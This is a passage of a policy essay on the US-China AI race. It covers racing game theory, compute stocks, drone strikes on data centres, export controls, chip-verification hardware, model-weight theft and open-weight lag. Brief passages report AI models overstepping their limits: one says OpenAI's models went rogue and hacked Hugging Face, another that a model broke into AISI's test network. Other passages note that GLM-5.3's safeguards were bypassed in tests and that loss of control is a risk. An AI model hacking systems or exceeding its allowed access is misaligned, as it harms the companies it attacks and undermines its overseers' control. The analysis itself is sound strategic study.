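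They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their argument, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than about 11 per cent. They therefore say that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

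The conclusion depends on the payoffs assumed, which is why the figure is 11 per cent here and 80 per cent in the RAND example. Another of their examples also supports the case for racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and thinks the two outcomes equally bad. It will then build. To change its mind, an agreement would have to cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent. Their case is strongest against people who believe that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that expected only a bigger economy and a better army would have less reason either to race or to fear the race.

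Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement would be fairly easy to check, because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy. But in Kreps and colleagues' volume, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian forms are often identical and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. The two views are compatible if a superintelligence project is easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that would be harder if companies reached superintelligence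 by steadily improving commercial products.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In Root's simplest game, cooperation would give the United States and China the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

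Repetition helps cooperation in one of these RAND papers and harms it in the other. Game theory allows both results. If rivals know which round will be the last, each will cheat in it. Expecting that, each will also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can survive if nobody knows when the game will end.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, while in Root's game both countries are stuck sabotaging each other and would prefer to stop. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to worry less about that outcome: mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. Sabotage could well reduce growth in both countries but give everyone more time.

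Rendall and colleagues also name three dangers for a country deciding whether to enter a race. It might lose, since at most one side can win. The race might start a war by encouraging governments to automate military decisions and by making the balance of power harder to judge. And humanity might lose control of AI altogether. Previous arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new, and it is the danger that could make c enormous in the RAND model.

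Many people are unconvinced that the risk is so large. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and point to the 2023 Bletchley Park safety summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and to the government safety institutes that followed. But those events are some years old now, and Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

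### Would a faster race be a safer one?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be the wait before AGI arrives, when governments know that something very powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter wait would leave less time for mistakes, and once AGI arrived, it might help governments simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

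Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed is the danger because companies that compete fiercely cut corners. He sees this happening already. Outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Under their published safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may all relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects armed forces to come under the same pressure, and fears a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before any human understands what is happening.

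Kreps and Brundage disagree about how much racing would raise the yearly risk of war. Suppose misjudgement has a 2 per cent chance of causing a war in each year before AGI. The chance of war is then about 33 per cent over 20 years and about 10 per cent over five. Racing to shorten the wait from 20 years to five would therefore make war less likely unless it raised the yearly risk to almost 8 per cent. Kreps would say that the risk need not come near that figure, while Brundage lists reasons why it might. The calculation leaves out accidents and loss of control, which a shorter wait does not in itself make less likely.

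Kreps's argument also depends on how long AGI would take if states did not hurry, because hurrying can save little time if the wait is already short. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since 2025 has been much closer to his timetable.

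She also asks for a fast race that is open enough for governments to follow each other's results, computing resources and models. Her argument depends mostly on that openness, which would also reduce uncertainty in a slow race. She admits that a state which reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not, and racing gives both sides more reason to hide their progress. The volume's editors think who is right will depend partly on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Companies shortened their safety testing as competition grew, which favours Brundage's view.

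### Are the United States and China racing?

American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea that the United States and China are in an escalating race powerful but misleading.

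The American government talks as if it were in an AI race, but its actions are less consistent. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that thought everything depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to loosen them.

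Experts disagree more about China. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. But the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Beijing and several provinces have had AGI initiatives since 2020, and that a national plan of August 2025 included targets linked to AGI. It argues that the Communist Party sees frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as supporting each other. Chinese companies also have their own ambitions, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

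CNAS takes a middle position, that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This seems the best reading of the evidence. The Jamestown Foundation's documents show that Chinese planners want AGI, but they could want it and still develop it at the baseline pace in the RAND model. Accelerating would mean giving up safety or other goals to get there first, and there is little public sign of that. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They describe only China's public behaviour, since a secret programme would be hard to see.

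Beliefs could still produce a race even though the evidence does not show one. A Chinese leader who follows American spending and speeches might reasonably think the United States is very unlikely to be cautious, and by the RAND model's logic should then accelerate. Rendall and colleagues fear this result. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is seeking superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to American sources, including technology companies that benefit from the claim.

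Washington would have trouble correcting the impression. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country chooses its own pace, but in the United States companies have mostly chosen it. An American promise to slow down would convince Beijing only if the US government could hold those companies to it.

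## Computing power as target, yardstick and bottleneck

Chinese officials would have more reason to trust an American promise to slow down AI development if they could check it, and compute is the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to check. Chips need large buildings, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars, and a few companies make and own most of them, whereas satellites can't photograph algorithms. These features also let a government attack a rival's compute or try to cut off its supply.

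### How much there is and who has it

Analysts often measure AI compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would do the same amount of arithmetic. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The total stock grew 2.6-fold over the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

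The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for them and, for comparison, its estimate for a site in Inner Mongolia, from *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
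| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world total is growing more slowly, so if both trends hold, the largest site's share of it will rise by about a quarter each year.

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts chips by location or by ownership. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. By ownership, China's share was just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while five American companies held more than 70 per cent. The ownership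 figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Data centres under attack

Iran hit commercial data centres in the first days of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked it to the support such centres give enemy forces. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's Claude. No public evidence shows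 whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

Russia and Ukraine both treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. This casts doubt on a belief, reported by Kahn, that nobody had deliberately targeted data centres from the air before the Gulf strikes. The Gulf sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and none was an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). However, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI.

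The strikes did lasting damage. AWS protects its buildings with guards, fences and cameras, which stop intruders but not missiles. An attacker may not need to hit the server halls, since knocking out some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline. AWS reported progress with repairs in the Emirates in the first week, but six months later it said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A few drones can ruin a site without doing much harm to an owner as large as Amazon, which kept growing and committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026.

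### How much time an attack buys

Suppose an attack destroys a share f of a country's compute. What survives is 1 − f of the old total, which has to double log2(1/(1 − f)) times to get back to where it was. So

delay = log2(1/(1 − f)) × doubling time

If computing power doubles every nine months, losing half of it causes a setback of nine months, and losing 90 per cent causes a setback of about 30 months. This assumes that the surviving compute grows by the same percentage each month as before the loss.

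That assumption is pessimistic for the victim if its chip suppliers are untouched. When a country's compute doubles every nine months, the next nine months' deliveries equal all the compute it has ever installed. If those deliveries arrive as planned and there is somewhere to plug them in, the country regains its old level after log2(1 + f) doublings, which is at most nine months.

| Share destroyed | Delay if regrowth follows the old trend | Time to regain the old level if deliveries continue as planned |
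|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5.3 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8.3 months |

The actual delay probably lies between the two columns, because new chips need new buildings. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An attacker that also destroyed chip factories or power stations could cause a longer delay than either column gives.

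Destroying a large share of the computing power in the United States would be hard. Google held about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. If the total has since grown 2.6-fold, the world now has roughly 52 million and the United States about 37 million. The five giant American sites hold 4.9 million, so losing all of them would remove about 13 per cent of the country's compute and set it back less than two months. An attacker that wanted to destroy half would have to hit a long list of targets, which is why Mazarr doubted the threat. A single developer could still suffer badly, since it may depend on one or two sites for its largest training runs.

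China would take longer to replace lost compute. It had about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right, and Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will make about 880,000 in 2026. At that pace, with Huawei as the only supplier, replacing half of China's compute, about one million H100 equivalents, would take nearly 14 months rather than nine. Imports would shorten that, but China would still recover more slowly. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation, and they have more to fear from an exchange of attacks on data centres than the Americans do.

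Losing a data centre also need not delay a project. If a government's most important AI project used a fifth of the national compute, an attacker would have to destroy more than four-fifths of the total before the project ran short of chips. Commercial customers would lose service first. Researchers would keep what they had learned, and backup copies of the models would survive elsewhere. The delay formula therefore measures lost compute and probably overstates lost progress.

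### Taiwan and the risk of a sudden sprint

Taiwan's TSMC does nearly all of the world's leading-edge chip fabrication and packaging. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwan's industry has more than 300 companies covering the whole chain from design to testing, so a single new factory elsewhere cannot replace it. The supply of compute would therefore be at stake in a confrontation over Taiwan.

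A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would stop most new chips but leave existing ones running. Nvidia will supply about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, roughly 26 times Huawei's output. The United States would keep its large stock, which Huawei would need about four decades to match at its 2026 rate. China could therefore stop the gap from widening, though it could not quickly overturn the balance. That might tempt a government that expected to fall further behind every year, which gives the old dispute over Taiwan some of the logic of a preventive attack.

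China has strong reasons to hold back. Epoch AI estimates, using a model that includes a shock to Taiwan, that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. That estimate covers the whole economy, however, and China's dependence on Taiwan for AI chips is falling. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor dies made by Taiwan's TSMC, but Huawei's newer chips are likely to rely much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the stakes would rise for Washington if China freed itself from Taiwanese factories much faster than the United States did, because a disruption would then hurt Americans more. Crisis stability would be weakest while that gap lasted, and building factories in the United States is one of the few remedies that would not threaten anyone.

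A government that suddenly concentrated its compute could also frighten a rival. Suppose a country normally spends a fifth of its compute on training its best model, and in a crisis orders its companies to devote all of it to one project. That project would have five times as much compute, an increase that would otherwise take about 21 months if compute doubles every nine months. Such an order would resemble sending bombers to their runways. A rival that thought it had two years to respond might conclude that it had only weeks.

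Outsiders might miss a shift of computing power from serving customers to training, or think they had seen one when nothing had happened. Satellite images can show whether a building is running. Epoch AI, for example, judged one at Horinger operational partly from the coloured blurs left by its moving cooling fans. But the images cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a model. After the Iranian strikes, AWS advised customers in the Gulf to move their work to other regions, and during a crisis between AI powers a rival could mistake an evacuation like that for a sprint. Advance notice of large moves would help, though a government preparing a real sprint would also describe it as an evacuation.

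### Do export controls slow a rival or spur it on?

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the most recent evidence suggests that these restrictions have slowed China considerably. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will raise its output from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026 but will still produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, because its chips are far weaker.

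The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about half have none, and about a third use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. That stockpile is running out. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Controls on manufacturing equipment also prevent SMIC from matching TSMC's most advanced processes before 2030.

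Controls have also pushed China towards its own chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China after tighter American rules halted Nvidia's official exports. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. But the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* says that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and have since tried both to keep buying American ones and to replace them. If so, selling China more chips would not persuade it to stop building its own.

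The US decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 could add more to China's computing power than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The Council also claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even with a hundredfold increase by 2027, but on Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match what Nvidia is making this year. Chinese companies can also rent compute in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal.

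Whether slowing China makes the race more stable depends on what the United States does with its lead. In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is worthwhile because it improves a country's chance of coming first, and a country far ahead in compute has little left to gain from it. Export controls could therefore give the United States room to be cautious. But Roussel and colleagues found that the state behind is more reluctant to pause, and controls put China in that position and give it a grievance. Selling chips to China might ease the pressure, but Powell's warning about concessions that strengthen a rival applies. Controls look most defensible as a bargaining tool that Washington could relax in return for restraint it can verify.

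### What inspectors could check

Verification would start with counting AI chips, which is feasible because few factories make them. Public trade data already allow a crude count. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it.

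The next step is to find the data centres. Epoch AI has catalogued 99 AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent). Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a large part of the world's compute could be in buildings that no outsider has identified.

Inspectors who got inside a building would still need to know what the chips were doing, and the owners would not want to tell them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed answer, in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor that checks everything passing in and out. The small processors on many chips pool their records and sign a summary, such as a statement that a model took less than a set amount of computing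 to train, without revealing the exact amount or any technical detail. If anyone tampers with the case, the device erases the keys it needs to sign such statements. States could also require a software update every three months to keep the chips working.

Only parts of this existed when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Companies were already selling confidential computing, which encrypts data inside a chip and lets users verify some facts about it, but it did not yet work across groups of AI chips. Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support this. The rest was still a proposal, including a case that could resist tampering by a determined government and an openly published design that rivals would trust. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

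Trust in the design may be harder to achieve than the engineering. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest, among other solutions, that each bloc build its own checking processor and that the chip lock itself unless the two agree. Inspectors would also closely examine finished devices chosen at random. If they test one in a thousand and a cheat has slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 the chance is over 99 per cent, but with a single chip it is one in a thousand. Sampling would therefore probably expose a large secret training project, but not a cheat who needed only one doctored device to extract a model.

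Chips sold before any agreement would lack these devices, so the agreement would have to register those chips too. If every new AI chip carried a device from now on, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the world's AI compute after 27 months, but they would still equal all the AI compute that exists today, which is more than enough to train any current model.

### Why a compute limit wears out

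Compute is a poor measure of how capable a rival's AI is, and a government that judged its rival by chips alone would be badly wrong about how much time it had. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, a lead of more than two years if compute doubles every nine months. Yet the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. The gap in models is smaller partly because most American compute serves customers rather than training models, and partly because of copying.

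Better algorithms cause a further problem for any agreement that caps the compute used in training. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer who stayed at the cap could build a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to a ninth of its original level, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites. Aarne and Petrie accept that all technical thresholds are imperfect and want states to monitor and renegotiate them. Renegotiation would matter most after a sudden improvement in algorithms, but it would also be hardest then, because the state that found the improvement would have a reason to keep it secret.

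### Openness against protection

A registry of chip locations made for inspectors would also help an attacker choose bombing targets. The signed summaries could hide what a data centre computes, but not where it is. The Iranian strikes have given owners more reason to conceal their data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground sites.

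Burying a data centre at a declared address would let rivals verify it while making it harder to destroy, much as Cold War satellites could count missile silos built to survive an attack. It would also weaken MAIM, because a buried site is harder to sabotage. For smaller sites, the devices on the chips could confirm an approximate location, perhaps only the country, which would satisfy a treaty without revealing where to strike.

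Nobody can hide the very largest sites, because each draws as much power as a mid-sized city. Hiding smaller sites is realistic, and those are the ones inspectors would most need to see as algorithms improve and compute limits fall.

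## Model weights: theft, copying and open release

A finished model is a file of numbers, so backup copies can outlast the data centre that trained it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Unlike stealing a missile or chip, copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on the views of 21 security experts, an adversary could easily deploy stolen weights, but the weights are unusually easy to defend because the file is so large. A spy can memorise an algorithm or describe it over the phone, but can't do either with a terabyte of numbers. If a network lets out only ten gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte takes 100 days, which gives defenders time to detect the theft.

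Stolen weights are also useless without compute. If China stole the best American model, it would have an equally capable model at once, but its smaller stock of chips would limit it to about a seventh as many copies as the United States could run. That gap matters most for work that needs huge numbers of copies, such as automated research.

### Copies that survive an attack

Hidden copies make an attack on data centres less worthwhile by reducing s, which in the rule for preventive attacks is the share of the danger that an attack removes. In the earlier example, q was 0.5 and attacking meant a loss of 20 for the government. Cutting s from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce the expected loss that the attack prevents from 25 to 15, which is less than 20, so the government would not attack.

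Hiding a copy of a model's weights is much cheaper than hiding a missile. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy. It would destroy every copy 59 per cent of the time if there were five, but only 12 per cent of the time if there were 20. However, each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. If they have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing any given copy, their annual chance of getting at least one is about 5 per cent with five copies and 18 per cent with 20. Encryption helps, but the owner then has to guard the key, which is short enough for a spy to memorise.

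Surviving copies of a decisive model provide part of the benefit of a second-strike capability, because they remove a reason to use the model early in a crisis. A government whose only copy sat in one exposed building would have a reason to use it before an attack destroyed it.

A missile submarine carries the weapons it needs to retaliate, but a hidden copy of a model's weights is useless without chips and electricity, which the attack may have destroyed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little computing to break into AISI's unguarded test network, but nobody knows whether a model running on a few surviving servers could do devastating harm to a country on alert. Threats to retaliate for an attack on data centres still depend on ordinary military forces.

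Copies also preserve only what already exists, while a preventive attack usually aims to stop the rival's next model. The owner can resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but only in a surviving data centre. Copies made after saboteurs corrupted the model would be corrupt too.

Schelling recommended retaliatory weapons that could survive a first strike. Hidden copies of a model's weights could survive one too, but a rival has less reason to welcome them because they would also survive an agreement to delete them. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up, but nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. An agreement to give up a dangerous model would therefore have to control the compute needed to run it.

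### What a discovered theft would mean

Suppose that, during a confrontation over Taiwan, American investigators find Chinese hackers inside an AI company's network. The hackers may want to copy the model's weights, or they may be preparing to delete or corrupt them when fighting starts. Both require much the same access, so investigators who caught the hackers early might not be able to tell which they intended. Even proof that the hackers had copied the weights would not rule out a planned attack, because a state planning to destroy its rival's data centres would have good reason to copy the model first.

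A successful theft also gives a thief that feared falling behind less reason to launch a preventive attack, because it has caught up. The victim, however, has suddenly lost ground. In Fearon's model, sudden jumps in a rival's power cause war, and few could be as abrupt as one gained by stealing an AI model's weights. The thief would need time to get the AI running on a large scale, and the victim might want to strike its data centres before then. Between nuclear powers, the risk of escalation would usually rule out bombing them. Covert sabotage would be more likely, and it could easily provoke sabotage in return.

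The victim of a break-in may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, as Palmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*. Companies around the world keep models on Hugging Face, so during a crisis a government could have mistaken the same break-in for a rival's attempt at theft.

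Few thefts are publicly known. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, appeared online. OpenAI had a significant breach the same year, and IAPS says the company did not notify the authorities because it judged the attacker was acting alone. There is no public confirmation that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

That silence is weak evidence. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years, and that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. If a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would become public, hearing nothing should lower its estimate of theft only to about 26 per cent.

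### How far open models trail the frontier

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how fast abilities spread without theft. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model, whose weights are private, matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

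Most other measurements give longer lags. The table adds estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
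| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

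The last two rows suggest why the estimates differ. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. A government trying to judge a rival should probably give more weight to private tests. The lags are also measured from the day a closed model became available to the public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company holds a model back for three months, its lead is three months longer than the table shows.

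The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

### Copying through outputs

Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers without obtaining its weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai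 did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Distillation could explain a large part of China's progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America leads China by about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add roughly seven more. American AI companies would benefit from rules against distillation, so their estimate may be too high.

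A distilled model is a poorer copy than a stolen one. In tests by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. IFP adds that a small model gains less from a large model's answers than a bigger one would, so a shortage of chips also limits distillation. Distillation is also less dangerous than theft in a crisis, because the copier gets access as a customer and few governments would mistake fake accounts for preparations for war.

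### Does copying calm the race?

Copying shrinks the first-mover advantage (A − B in Abraham and colleagues' model) because the loser soon has much the same abilities. This does not depend on a promise from the winner, which would be unenforceable. The law professor Gilad Abiri makes a similar argument against deregulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a temporary gain in speed.

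Open release also reduces uncertainty about what a rival can do. AISI and CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models directly, and they learn far more this way than by counting data centres in satellite images. The results give only a lower limit on the developer's capabilities, because it may have kept a better model private.

The opposing argument is that copying weakens the incentive for restraint. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and wants to spend three months making its next model safer. Without theft, it would still be five months ahead after the pause. If its rival steals the current model at the start of the pause and improves it at the leader's usual pace, the leader would be three months behind. The leader's expected lead after the pause is positive only if the chance of theft is below five in eight, and a cautious government would want the risk to be much lower. IFP accordingly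 argues that a longer, better-protected lead would let American companies move compute from automated research to work on alignment and security.

Companies have kept racing even though open-weight models have been close behind for years, which counts against the idea that copying calms the race. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. American companies have greatly increased their spending since then. A lead of a few months is evidently still very valuable to a company whose customers want the best model, and it would be more valuable to a government that expected automated research to widen it. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from companies, and governments might value a short lead differently.

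An episode in 2026 partly supports the worry about restraint. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's new open-weight model also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a useful head start, but only of about five months.

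Open release also gives these abilities to people outside either government, and AISI stresses that it can't be reversed. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, and the House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. As more people gain these abilities, rival governments will have more unexplained break-ins to blame on each other.

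### Chinese models in American companies

American companies already make heavy use of Chinese model weights. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives two examples, with figures from the House report. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing a single model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

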